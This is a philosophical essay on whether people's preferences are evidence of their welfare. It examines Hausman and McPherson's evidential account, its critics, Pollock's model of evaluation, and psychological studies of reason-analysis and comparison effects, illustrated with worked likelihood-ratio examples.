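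Evolutionary debunkers think that realists cannot explain why our attitudes would match objective values. Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), argues that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value. If selection had nothing to do with objective values, our attitudes would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp objective values, but Street replies that this is a scientific claim and that there is a simpler explanation. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children was good. Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes, so she rejects realism rather than trust in preferences.

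Carruthers's account of valence gives the debunking argument some support. Selection could have given people a wish for admiration whether or not admiration makes their lives better. If so, the wish is almost no evidence that it does (the likelihood ratio is about 1), unless what helped our ancestors reproduce also tends to be good for people.

Realists reply that the things we evolved to want do tend to be good. We evolved to avoid injury, hunger and isolation, which are bad for people and also made it harder to raise children. Debunkers object that we know these things are bad only through attitudes that selection has shaped. Realists can answer that we also have to use our senses to check our senses. But we can't explain how eyesight evolved without assuming there were things to see, such as cliffs our ancestors had to avoid, whereas debunkers can describe how our desires evolved without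 assuming that anything was good.

The realist's reply is strongest if pleasure and suffering are what make a life go well or badly. In that case, the man's good and bad nights were part of his welfare, and the wants he learned from them depend on what they are evidence of. A realist who thinks that knowledge is good even for people who take no pleasure in it still has to explain why its being good would have led anyone to want it.

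## Preferences as evidence of a person's welfare

Realists and subjectivists explain differently why people might want what is good, and they are unlikely to agree soon. Hausman and McPherson think an official who must choose now between a bypass and a hospital wing doesn't need to wait for them to agree, because preferences can be evidence of people's welfare whichever theory of welfare is true.

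Hausman and McPherson offered this argument as a partial defence of welfare economics, and of cost-benefit analysis in particular. In a cost-benefit analysis, an economist estimates how much people would pay for each policy, takes those amounts as a sign of what they prefer, and takes getting what they prefer as a measure of their welfare. Hausman and McPherson think this method has only a tenuous claim to promote welfare, but that economists can keep part of it if they find a better reason for the last step.

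### Why they reject the constitutive claim

The constitutive claim would justify that step directly. If people are better off simply because they get what they prefer, then measuring how well their preferences are satisfied also measures their welfare. Hausman and McPherson reject the claim because they think it obvious that people's preferences are not always self-interested and that, even when they are, false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

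A woman who takes a useless herbal remedy instead of an antibiotic gets what she prefers and stays ill. Defenders of the constitutive claim usually answer that only informed preferences count. In a passage Fumagalli quotes, Hausman and McPherson concede that this answer removes most of the difficulties with actual preferences. But they deny that preferring something makes it better for a person, "no matter what conditions one imposes" on the preference.

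One reason informed preferences can fail to track a person's welfare is that they need not be self-interested. A mother may prefer to suffer an injury herself rather than let her child suffer it. Even if she knows every relevant fact and reasons perfectly, she will be worse off if she gets what she prefers. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone wants a stranger's life to go well. If the stranger flourishes but the person who wanted this never hears of it, it is hard to believe her own life has gone better.

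A defender could restrict the claim again, to informed preferences about the person's own good. But then her good seems to be something her preference is about, and she could be right or wrong about it. That makes it hard to see how the preference could also make what she prefers good for her.

Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that the best reason for policy to respond to preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. When they are not good evidence, he sees little reason to satisfy them. Someone who holds the constitutive claim about actual preferences cannot agree, since on that view the woman with the herbal remedy gains something just by getting it.

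### Three conditions

Hausman gives the fullest version of the evidential claim in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. As Hersch sets it out, a person's choice is evidence of what is good for her when she has true beliefs about her options, is competent to judge what is good for her, and aims at her own good in choosing.

Hersch illustrates the conditions with a woman who has a drink laced with arsenic in front of her. If she correctly believes that the drink will kill her, judges that dying would be bad for her, and is choosing for her own good, she will leave it alone. If she doesn't know what arsenic is, she may drink it because of a false belief. If she is in emotional turmoil, she may know what the drink will do but misjudge whether death would be good for her. She might also know that the drink will kill her and correctly judge that this is bad for her, but drink it anyway because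 her death is the only way to convince the authorities that arsenic has poisoned the water supply of millions of people.

Hersch adds two everyday cases in which a person does not aim at her own welfare. A smoker keeps smoking out of weakness of will, though she knows she would be better off without cigarettes. A mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. Whether she acts from sympathy or from a commitment to helping, her giving the sandwich away is not evidence that she was better off without it.

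When all three conditions hold, the evidential claim is close to a truism. If someone knows her options, judges them well and chooses what she judges best for her, her choice is a good sign of what is best for her. The substantial question is how often people meet the conditions. Hausman himself conceded in 2016, in a remark Fumagalli quotes, that the conditions taken together "are often not met".

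Even with that concession, preferences remain useful evidence. Suppose that each condition holds in 80 per cent of choices, independently of the others and of which option is better. All three then hold in about 51 per cent. Suppose also that people prefer the better of two options 90 per cent of the time when all three conditions hold, and half the time otherwise. An observer who cannot tell which choices meet the conditions should expect people to prefer the better option about 70 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4, compared with 9 if she knew that the conditions held.

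When a condition fails, though, people may do worse than a coin toss. If they prefer the worse option 70 per cent of the time in those cases, perhaps because advertisers exploit the failures, the overall figure drops to 61 per cent and the ratio to about 1.5. So an economist needs to know whether the failures push people towards the worse option, as well as how often they occur.

### Platitudes in place of a theory

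Hausman uses platitudes about welfare to check the conditions about competence and aim. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo calls these platitudes a "folk theory" of welfare. Fanciullo's examples are that good friends typically make people's lives better and that adequate nutrition makes a person better off, other things being equal.

Hersch treats a platitude as a commonly agreed claim about what is good for people *other things being equal*, such as that a weekend of recreation is better for a person than a weekend of work. Because of that qualification, the claim can be true even though Casey would earn an extra million dollars by working this weekend instead of going rock climbing. But the qualification also means that the claim can't settle what Casey should do. Hersch thinks researchers could find out what the platitudes are by asking people, although he leaves open how many have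 to agree, and whether the relevant people are all adults, all reasonable people or just the officials making the policy.

On Hersch's charitable reading, an economist starts with choices where a platitude settles what is better for people, then extends her trust to similar choices where no platitude does. She might find that people avoid spoiled food, and conclude that people choosing in similar circumstances generally meet all three conditions. Hersch's examples of questions that no platitude settles include whether the law should require people to have health insurance.

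Hersch notes that extending trust in this way is an induction, with the usual problems, and he accepts it for the sake of argument. A more specific worry is that platitudes are obvious, so the choices they settle are mostly easy ones. If 95 people in 100 avoid spoiled food, it doesn't follow that 95 in 100 will pick the insurance policy that suits them. An economist who judges people's reliability by their easy choices will tend to overestimate how well they make the hard ones, where she needs their preferences as evidence.

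Hausman could reduce this bias by looking at how people choose as well as what they choose. Another platitude is that people judge things better when they have tried them before, are sober and are not in a hurry. An economist can check for these conditions even if she doesn't know which option is better. Parents who have washed and ironed school shirts for years meet them when choosing between cotton and polyester, but most people buying their first health insurance policy do not.

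### What makes a preference self-interested

The condition about aims is harder to state than it looks. For example, someone might want to be a chimera, the monster of Greek myth that is part lion, part goat and part snake.

If a self-interested preference is just a preference about oneself, then a woman's preference to be a chimera is self-interested, since it concerns only her own body. But she may want this because she finds chimeras magnificent, without thinking she would be better off as one. Her preference is then a poor guide to her welfare, even if her beliefs about chimeras are accurate.

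One could instead call a preference self-interested when the person holds it because she believes the option is better for her. This definition is closest to Hausman's requirement that the choice aim at the person's own good, and it excludes someone who merely admires monsters. But it also excludes many ordinary preferences. A man who phones an old friend usually wants to hear how the friend is and isn't thinking about his own welfare, yet most people would take his wanting to call as some evidence that the friendship is good for him.

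One could include the telephone call again by counting a preference as self-interested when what the person wants is in fact part of her welfare, even if she doesn't think of it that way. The man's preference would then qualify if friendship is part of a good life. But applying this test to the would-be chimera requires first deciding what welfare consists in, which the evidential account was meant to make unnecessary.

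Fanciullo makes a different proposal, starting from Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. In one sense Jill prefers wine, and in another she prefers water, given her promise. Fanciullo calls her preference for water *behavioural*, because it reflects everything that moves her, and her preference for wine *genuine*, because it reflects only what attracts or repels her. By definition, people choose what they behaviourally prefer, but Fanciullo thinks that only genuine preferences are closely connected with welfare. On his account, a choice is self-interested when it rests on the person's genuine attractions and aversions. When all of Hausman's conditions hold, people choose what they most genuinely prefer, and Fanciullo thinks this explains why the conditions seem plausible.

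Fanciullo also thinks that people's choices depart from their genuine preferences too often to be even evidence of them. His examples are going to the dentist and getting up for an early meeting. The dentist seems a bad example. Someone who goes despite loathing it is usually doing what is better for her, and an observer who wants to know what is good for her teeth should go by her choice rather than her loathing. Fanciullo could answer that she is also averse to toothache, so she genuinely prefers to go once all her aversions are counted. But then her choice matches her genuine preference.

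Hausman would have difficulty using this proposal in any case. Fanciullo links genuine preferences to welfare by arguing that a person is at least somewhat better off whenever such preferences seem to her to be satisfied. That is a substantive claim about what is good for people, so someone who wants to remain neutral between theories of welfare can't assume it.

### Whether the person's judgment does all the work

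Suppose Hausman says a preference is self-interested when it follows the person's belief about what is better for her. Her judgment about her own welfare may then seem to be the real evidence, and her preference may seem to add nothing to it.

Suppose a woman judges that moving to the coast would be better for her but prefers to stay near her elderly father. An observer who wants to know about *her* welfare should surely listen to her judgment. If her preference had followed entirely from her judgment, it would have added no evidence about her welfare once she had sincerely said what she thought best for her.

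Hausman's best answer is that observers seldom know the person's judgment. A shop records what its customers bought, but not what they thought would be good for them. Their choices are then evidence of their judgments, which are in turn evidence of their welfare, with some information lost at each stage. Suppose the man choosing between flats judges A better for him with probability 0.8 if A is better and 0.4 if B is, a likelihood ratio of 2. If he prefers the flat he judges better nine times out of ten, whichever it is, the probability that he prefers A is 0.74 if A is better and 0.42 if B is. The ratio falls only to about 1.8, so someone who knows his choice but not his judgment loses very little evidence.

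A preference can also contain evidence that the person's judgment lacks. The man may tell his sister that flat B is better for him, because it is cheaper and closer to work, and still want A. If wanting is even roughly a way of perceiving value, his reluctance to take B may come from something he noticed at the viewing but couldn't put into words. His judgment wouldn't screen off that part of his preference. But we can't give this answer and keep the reading of "self-interested" that the argument started with, because his preference no longer follows from his beliefs about his own welfare.

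### How reliable, and compared with what

Sarch wants Hausman and McPherson to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of welfare, or in some other sense the best evidence we have. Asking for sufficient reliability is reasonable, because some evidence of welfare is too weak to justify cost-benefit analysis. A preference with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, for example, raises a probability of 50 per cent only to about 51 per cent.

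Hausman can fairly reply that no single threshold would be right for every purpose. If a council has to choose between two equally expensive playground designs and knows nothing else about them, it should follow even a slight preference among the local children. But it would need a much stronger preference to override medical evidence that one surface causes more broken wrists. Even without a general threshold, economists still have to estimate how reliable preferences are in the case at hand.

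Sarch allows an alternative, which is to show that preferences are in some other sense our *best* evidence of welfare. This could be enough for an official who has to make a decision, because even a weak guide is worth following if there is no better one. But a cost-benefit analysis typically relies on what people would pay and leaves out surveys of how satisfied they are. If those surveys are better evidence, the fact that preferences are also evidence doesn't justify an economist in ignoring them.

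Fumagalli, citing Sarch, raises a more serious objection that it is hard to establish whether preferences are reliable without relying on a particular theory of welfare. A mathematician might prefer a hard problem that will make her miserable for years to an easier one that she would enjoy. Her preference is probably a mistake if welfare consists in pleasant experience, but she may well be right if understanding something difficult is good for her in itself. The same preference, formed in the same way, could therefore have a likelihood ratio well above 1 on one theory and well below 1 on the other.

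Hausman and McPherson claim, in a line that Fumagalli quotes, that preferences meeting their conditions are reliable "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts". In one sense, the mathematician's case is consistent with this. If welfare is pleasant experience, she has misjudged what is good for her, so she fails the competence condition and the account doesn't apply to her. But whether she meets that condition depends on which theory of welfare is true, so an observer without a theory can't tell. Platitudes don't help the observer either, because the claim that enjoyment is good for people is a platitude, and the claim that achievement is good for them is one too, or close to it.

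### Rival measures

Even if platitudes do show when preferences are evidence of welfare, Hersch's objection remains that they support rival measures in the same way.

Surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives are good evidence only if people can evaluate how their lives are going, and it is a platitude that most people usually can. But Hersch cites experiments by Norbert Schwarz and others in which people reported greater happiness with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copying machine, receiving a chocolate bar, sitting in a pleasant room or watching the German football team win a championship match. It is also a platitude that a dime doesn't noticeably improve a person's life, so we know to distrust the answers of people who have just found one. Hausman recommends using platitudes in the same way to judge when choices are good evidence.

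Officials also have records of life expectancy, literacy, crime and calorie intake, as well as specialised questionnaires, such as one that the European Foundation for Osteoporosis developed for patients with fractured vertebrae. On Hausman's account, if platitudes count against every measure but one, officials should use the one that remains, whether or not that is preferences. If several measures remain, or no platitude applies to any of them, the account doesn't rank them.

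This matters because the measures can disagree. Hersch's main example is the paradox named after the economist Richard Easterlin. In 1974 he asked why richer people within a country tend to report greater happiness, when the association between income and happiness is much weaker between countries and over time. Michael Hagerty and Ruut Veenhoven disputed his findings in 2003, as did Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers in 2008, and Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010. If Easterlin is right, an official who measures welfare by income per head will assess policies for economic growth very differently from one who relies on reported satisfaction. Stevenson and Wolfers reject his conclusion, but agree that if growth does little for people's welfare, it should not be a primary goal of government. Hersch's other example is the colonoscopy study, in which patients preferred the procedure that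 caused more total pain, summed moment by moment.

The income case may be a less clear conflict than Hersch suggests. A worker who takes a better-paid job chooses a higher income for himself while most other people's incomes stay the same, so his choice is no evidence about what happens when everyone's income rises. If he gains partly by being able to outbid his neighbours for a house near a good school, each worker's preference for a rise could be a sound guide to his own welfare, even though a general rise made nobody much more satisfied. In that case, the mistake is using income per head to represent workers' preferences about their own incomes.

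But this explanation depends on facts about why people want money, and it won't remove every disagreement. Where a conflict remains, an official could in principle weigh one measure against the other. Suppose people's choices favour policy A with a likelihood ratio of 2, and a satisfaction survey favours policy B with a ratio of 3. If the two are independent and the official began with even odds, the probability that A is better is 40 per cent. If the ratios were swapped, it would be 60 per cent. The decision therefore depends on which measure deserves the higher ratio. From a platitude she can learn only that each measure deserves some trust, so Hersch's objection still applies.

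He considers other grounds officials might have for relying on preferences. Relying on them may show more respect for people's autonomy, and preferences may be easier to measure or to handle mathematically. But none of these advantages makes preferences a more accurate measure of welfare. He concludes that officials must either commit to a theory of welfare, choose a measure on pragmatic grounds, or give up trying to promote welfare through policy, and he finds none of these options attractive.

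### The case for going back to the constitutive claim

Fumagalli thinks economists are justified in relying on a theory of welfare, the constitutive claim restricted to informed preferences, although he doesn't claim it is the only plausible one. He objects that the evidential account offers no guidance where people fail to meet its conditions, or where nobody can tell whether they do. He quotes Hausman's reply, from *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), that knowing some of the things that generally contribute to welfare "gives content to talk of welfare without defining the term". Fumagalli answers that such general knowledge doesn't help in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree.

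On his own view, getting what one prefers makes one better off if the preference is suitably informed and consistent. Consistent preferences here are transitive, meaning that a person who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. He doesn't require complete information or flawless reasoning. Critics of the more demanding ideal version object that a perfectly informed person with unlimited cognitive powers would be so unlike the actual person that her preferences might have little to do with what is good for the actual person.

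Fumagalli's first argument for these requirements is that people do better by satisfying preferences that meet them. Misinformed preferences stop people from reaching their own goals, and intransitive ones can cost them money for nothing. Take someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she has A, she will pay a pound to exchange it for C, another pound to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. She then has A again and three pounds less. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people who noticed that their choices were intransitive were willing to revise them.

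He answers the complaint that economists can't observe informed preferences by arguing that they have more evidence than people's choices. They can ask what people would choose in hypothetical situations, ask factual questions to test whether people have understood the options, and use eye-tracking to see which options people looked at. When the amount someone would pay for a thing varies with how the question is asked, economists may still be able to set lower and upper limits on that amount. None of this requires them to assume that each person contains an inner rational agent with perfect preferences.

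Fumagalli also has an answer for people who think it obvious that friendship or health is good for its own sake. He distinguishes fundamental constituents of welfare from intermediate ones, which are good for their own sake but owe that status to something more basic. Friendship could be an intermediate constituent. A person's informed preference for it would then make it part of her welfare, and not just a means to it. So his theory doesn't need a complete list of good things, and it is compatible with the view that there are several.

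Hausman could accept most of this without giving up the evidential account. If people tend to do better when they satisfy informed and consistent preferences, then such preferences are good evidence of welfare, as he claims. The tendency supports the constitutive claim only if nothing else can explain it, but it could also arise because people who know the facts and aren't wasting pounds on circular exchanges are better placed to get whatever is good for them.

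The mother who would rather suffer an injury than see her child suffer it remains a difficulty for Fumagalli, since her preference can be perfectly informed and transitive. He classes such examples as contested cases, points out that every theory of welfare has some, and says that defenders of informed preferences can take different positions on them. This is a fair defence against the charge that only his theory has such problems, but it gives no reason to think that satisfying the mother's preference makes *her* better off. The evidential account easily explains why it doesn't, since her choice did not aim at her own good.

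### What Hausman can say about disagreement

Fumagalli's account also needs assumptions about welfare. He concedes that economists who reconstruct informed preferences usually rely on assumptions about what welfare is, and he attributes this to the notion of welfare being partly evaluative. Hausman can give the same explanation for the assumptions his evidential account needs. If both accounts need some prior knowledge of what is good for people, this need is not an objection to the evidential account in particular.

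People knew that boiling water is hotter than ice long before they had a theory of heat, and such facts were enough to expose a badly made thermometer. Similarly, we can know that hunger and loneliness are bad for people without knowing what makes these things bad, and we can use this knowledge to identify people who choose badly. This answers the objection that nobody can check preferences at all without a complete theory of welfare. But it doesn't help when two good thermometers disagree in the middle of the scale, which is the situation Hersch describes.

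Hausman also has a partial answer to Hersch's claim that preferences have only pragmatic advantages. Satisfaction surveys measure how people feel about the lives they already have. If a town is deciding whether to build a tram, nobody there can yet report how satisfied they are with it, and surveys from other towns won't reflect that this one is hilly and that most of its residents work at the same hospital. The residents know these things and will draw on them in forming their preferences about the tram, so there is reason to think their preferences are better evidence than satisfaction surveys, as well as more convenient. This advantage disappears once the tram has been running for five years and the residents can report how satisfied they are with it.

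People's preferences may diverge from their reports of how satisfied they are. Suppose most of a city's residents would vote to keep its tram, but report being no more satisfied on average than before it opened. An economist can look for a mistake in either measure, such as a false belief about what the tram costs them or a survey taken the morning after the local team lost. If she finds one, she can discount that measure without a theory of welfare. Otherwise, she has to ask whether having something they value makes the residents better off even if they feel no more satisfied, and theories of welfare disagree about the answer.

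## Judgments that start from a standard

Two residents of the city may both vote to keep its tram. One rides it every day and would miss it. The other has never used it, but she thinks a city should run whatever transport takes the most cars off the road, and she has read that trams do this better than buses. An economist can learn something from the first resident's vote about how good the tram is for the people who use it. The second resident's vote is evidence of what she has read and what she thinks transport is for, so an economist who already knows both learns nothing more from it.

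The second resident made a standard-first judgment, deriving her preference from a standard she already held. The first resident made a holistic judgment, responding to the tram as a whole without first scoring its features. People sometimes call standard-first judgments "analytic", but that word has two meanings.

### Two meanings of "analytic"

Philosophers call a statement analytic if the meanings of its words make it true. For example, if two outcomes are the same except that one contains less of something bad, then that one is better in that respect. If damp is bad and two flats differ only in how damp they are, we can know that the drier one is better in that respect without asking renters which they prefer.

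A renter who prefers the damper flat may have misread the listing or misunderstood the question. He may also grow ferns, so that damp isn't bad for him, or he may expect that flat's rent to be lower when the lease is renewed, so that damp isn't the only difference he sees between the flats. None of these possibilities counts against the statement, which would be true whatever he preferred.

But statements like this don't establish which things are bad, or which outcome is better overall. A funeral with less sadness is better in that respect, but a cheerful funeral might well be worse overall. G. E. Moore called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

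In the other sense, a judgment is analytic if the person makes it feature by feature. She chooses a standard, scores the options on it and prefers the one with the higher total. The meaning of "better" doesn't guarantee that she has chosen the right standard, so someone can disagree with her without misunderstanding anything.

### Two flats scored on three features

Nadia is choosing between a flat in Canal Street and one in Hill Road. She gives rent, light and commute weights of 5, 2 and 3, according to how much they matter to her, and marks each flat out of ten for each.

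| Feature | Weight | Canal Street | Hill Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Light | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Commute | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 66 | 64 |

Canal Street wins by two points, so Nadia prefers it. Suppose a colleague thinks that the flat with the higher total on her method is the better one for her seven times out of ten. When he sees the table, he should think it 70 per cent likely that Canal Street is better, and his estimate should stay at 70 per cent when she then tells him that she prefers it. Given these weights and marks, she would prefer Canal Street whether or not it was better, so her preference has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the table screens it off.

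If the colleague had known her method but not seen the table, her preference would have raised his confidence from 50 to 70 per cent, just as the friend's preference was evidence to anyone who hadn't read the surveyor's report.

If he has seen the table and she tells him she prefers Hill Road, he learns that she may have added up wrongly or been influenced by something that isn't in the table. Her preference is therefore evidence of how she applied the standard, but it can't show that rent deserves a weight of 5. If she moved one point of weight from rent to light, Hill Road would win by 68 to 62, and she would prefer it just as sincerely.

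The number of people who apply the same standard doesn't matter, just as it didn't matter how many followers Goldman's guru had. If thousands of applicants prefer a university because it tops a newspaper's ranking, the newspaper can't cite their preferences as evidence that its formula is good.

To defend her preference, Nadia has to defend her standard. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, calls a property better-making for a pair of things if the first is better whenever it has the property and the second lacks it. Rast thinks it would be absurd to say that one knife is better than another but that nothing about it makes it better. Pointing to the property is rarely a full justification, though. A buyer who says that one phone is better than another because it runs for 24 hours rather than eight still has to explain why battery life matters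 so much compared with the price or the camera. Nadia's marks correspond to the properties in such a justification, and her weights to how much each property matters.

Rast denies that desire could supply the missing part. In his view, we want one thing more than another because it is better, not the other way around. If the consequences turn out badly, we still say the person wanted it, but we take back the claim that it was better for her. This is a good argument against the constitutive claim about actual desires, though defenders can again reply that only informed preferences count. It is not an argument against the evidential claim. If people want things because those things are better, their wanting them is a sign that they are better.

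### What a holistic judgment can add

Nadia now visits both flats and, without scoring them, finds that she likes Hill Road more. She may be responding to the layout of the rooms, the noise from the street or the way a neighbour greeted her, none of which is in her table. Her colleague can't work out this preference from the weights and marks, so he can learn something new from it.

Suppose her liking for Hill Road has a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favour, even for someone who has seen the table. The odds that Canal Street is better fall from 7:3 to 7:6, and the probability from 70 per cent to 54 per cent. The colleague should still lean slightly towards Canal Street. If she liked Hill Road mainly for its light, which the table already includes, the ratio should be smaller. With a ratio of 1.3, the probability that Canal Street is better falls only to 64 per cent.

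A holistic judgment is also useful when features combine in ways that a weighted total can't represent. Rast notes that on an additive standard, a knife with a handle of quality 3 and a blade of sharpness 5 must be exactly as good as one with those scores reversed. A cook who picks up both knives may find that one is better. Rast suggests treating the combination as a further better-making property. If he is right, a standard can include any feature. But someone has to notice the combination before adding it to the standard, and she may notice it by preferring one knife before she can say why.

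Holistic judgments might themselves be standard-first judgments that people make without being aware of it. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, asks how an agent with limited memory, whether a person or a machine, could evaluate outcomes and plans. He argues that it could not store a ranking of every possible outcome. If 150 features matter and each can be present or absent, there are 2<sup>150</sup> combinations, or roughly 10<sup>45</sup>, and Pollock's own count is higher. He cites an estimate that a human brain stores about 10<sup>9</sup> bits. But an agent that stored a number for each feature would need only a few hundred entries, and could calculate its preferences when it needed them.

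The calculation is mostly addition. Where V is the value that the agent stores or works out, and P and Q are two features of an outcome,

V(P and Q) = V(P) + V(Q)

unless the agent has stored a separate value for the combination. Pollock's example of an exception is vanilla ice cream eaten just after a dill pickle. If ice cream has a value of 5 and a walk has a value of 3, an afternoon with both has a value of 8. But ice cream after a pickle needs its own entry, perhaps a value of 1, which replaces the total that the agent would otherwise have calculated.

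To evaluate a plan, the agent considers the ways it might turn out, adds up the changes in value in each case, and weights the results by their probabilities. The agent also has to consider its other plans. In one of Pollock's examples, someone who intends to visit a friend finds that she needs to run an errand. She could do both, but the visit would be too rushed to enjoy, so it is best for her to decide, in a single decision, to run the errand and drop the visit.

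Pollock thinks the stored values come from experience. If a woman longs to travel abroad because she expects to enjoy it, but then finds the flights boring and hates the food, he thinks it would be irrational for her to keep wanting to travel. He distinguishes her desire to travel from her general liking for travel, and both from how much she likes her situation while she is abroad. The last is the final test of the other two, though it also needs correcting if it depends on a false belief. For example, a physicist might be delighted because a machine has convinced him that he has found a unified field theory. Pollock thinks the physicist should value his situation by how much he would like it if he knew the truth.

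If Pollock is right, an observer who knew all of Nadia's stored values and all her beliefs about the flats could predict that she would like Hill Road, and would learn nothing when she said so. But nobody knows all of her stored values, including Nadia. Pollock accepts that people can't introspect numbers for their values. They imagine an option, notice how much they would like it and, when several outcomes are possible, "mush them all together" into a rough average. So although Nadia's holistic preference may also come from a calculation, it remains evidence, because nobody can inspect the calculation. The values behind it also have a different source from the weights in her table. She may have learned to dislike noise over years of sleeping badly after night shifts, whereas she could have copied the weights from a magazine.

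Pollock gives a strong argument against a stored ranking but a weaker one for addition, because an agent could also save memory by judging a new flat by its overall likeness to flats it remembers, without assigning values to separate features. Pollock says he is describing how people evaluate things, not what is really valuable. Someone who thinks welfare includes more than liking one's situation will think his final test sometimes gives the wrong result.

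### Jam and posters

Psychologists have tried to test whether people choose better or worse when they analyse their reasons. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings of the same jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed with the experts less than students who did not.

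In their second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course, which is closer to what Nadia did. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike than they are.

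Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) themselves point out in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that agreement with experts is a questionable measure of a good preference. A person who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has not obviously made a mistake. The researchers therefore ran a study in which they later asked people how happy they were with their choices.

Forty-three female undergraduates each looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The others were humorous, including one of a cat perched on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their degree subject and career plans. They all rated the posters and then chose one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

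Of the 21 students in the control group, 20 chose a painting (95 per cent). Of the 22 who had written reasons, 14 did (64 per cent). An average of about 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned the students and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. On a scale combining their answers, where zero is the average, the control group scored 0.26 and the group who had written reasons scored −0.26. But when they chose, the students who had written reasons had liked their posters at least as much as the control group did.

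Wilson and colleagues think that the students found it easier to describe what was good about the humorous posters than about the paintings. The students wrote down the reasons that came to mind and adopted the preferences those reasons supported. For each student, the researchers compared how favourable her reasons were about each poster with her later rating of it. The average correlation was 0.93, so her ratings added little to what her reasons had already shown. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a few weeks later the reasons had faded and the students' usual way of seeing posters had returned.

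The result is striking, but only nine people in the whole study chose a humorous poster, so there is little evidence about how such people felt later. The results also don't fully fit the explanation that students were less satisfied because their reasons had led them to the wrong kind of poster. If that were so, those who wrote reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy as the control group, but on average they were less happy. Wilson and colleagues warn, however, that comparisons between these subgroups are hard to interpret. Writing reasons may itself have made the students enjoy their posters less.

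Students who had taken few art courses accounted for most of the difference in satisfaction. Similarly, in an earlier study by Wilson, people who knew little about politics changed their political views after analysing them, while well-informed people did not. In another follow-up, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once, so the effect doesn't seem to come just from analysing too briefly. Wilson took part in all these studies, so they are weaker support than independent replications would be.

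Neither experiment tests standard-first judgment exactly. The students with the jams and posters thought up reasons on the spot, whereas Nadia chose her weights before marking the flats. Also, a poster is valuable to its owner mostly because she likes looking at it, which gives holistic judgments a large advantage. The rent matters to Nadia even when she isn't thinking about it, because she pays it every month. Wilson and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They say people who analyse why they like a can opener would probably not be misled, because the plausible reasons for liking one are few and mostly correct.

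### One at a time or side by side

Whether a person sees the options together can also affect how reliable her preference is. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

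Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. People who see the two dictionaries together can tell that one has twice as many entries. It seems right to trust the comparison here, since people buy dictionaries to look things up. But that verdict relies on a standard of our own, because the prices alone don't show which ranking is mistaken.

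Later researchers found similar reversals in other settings. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found that people choosing candidates for a task relied on past performance when they compared candidates directly, but gender stereotypes influenced them when they assessed candidates one at a time.

A comparison can also mislead. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, draws on experiments on contrast effects, in which something people have just considered pushes their judgment of the next thing in the opposite direction. For example, a snobbish buyer wants a car only if it is expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar seems too cheap to him on its own, but expensive enough next to a very cheap Kia. He then prefers the Jaguar because of a contrast that will be absent once he owns it.

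Jian's main example is Chad, who has to choose between his marriage and a new relationship. The new relationship seems endearingly quirky compared with his mundane marriage, so he leaves his wife. Once the marriage is over, he has nothing mundane to compare the new relationship with, and it loses its appeal. If he had considered each separately, he would have liked the marriage and not the new relationship.

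Checking that Chad's preferences are consistent would not help. If he could also live alone, and liked that least, he would rank the new relationship first, the marriage second and living alone last. This ranking is complete and transitive, even though a contrast effect put the new relationship above the marriage. Jian considers a stricter test, on which a comparison counts only if it rests on undistorted judgments. This test fits poorly in a theory of rational choice, because a rational choice is supposed to make sense from the person's actual point of view, distortions included. But a friend who wants to know which option is better for Chad, rather than whether his choice was rational, can give less weight to a preference that she thinks comes from contrast.

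Chad might avoid disappointment by reminding himself that the new relationship is quirkier than his marriage was. Jian objects that this would make his view of his present life depend on an option he no longer has, much as people dwell on money they have already spent. The objection seems fair, though the case is invented. The car-price experiments Jian cites show that context changes how expensive a car seems, but not how often contrast leads people to give up something they would have been happier with.

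By comparing, the dictionary buyers saw an advantage that lasts after they choose, since the larger dictionary still has its extra 10,000 entries when its owner has forgotten the smaller one. Chad also saw an advantage by comparing, but the quirkiness that attracted him disappears once he marries. So a person can compare options directly to find out how they differ, then ask whether each difference will still matter when she has only one of them.

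Scoring options on a standard does not remove contrast effects. Nadia may have given the Hill Road flat a 9 for light because she had just seen the gloomy one in Canal Street. She could avoid this by counting the hours of direct sun each living room gets, which will be the same whichever flat she sees first.

### Using each to correct the other

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium. Someone using it starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases. Where they conflict, she keeps revising whichever she has less reason to trust until they fit together. Nadia can do the same with her standard and her holistic preference.

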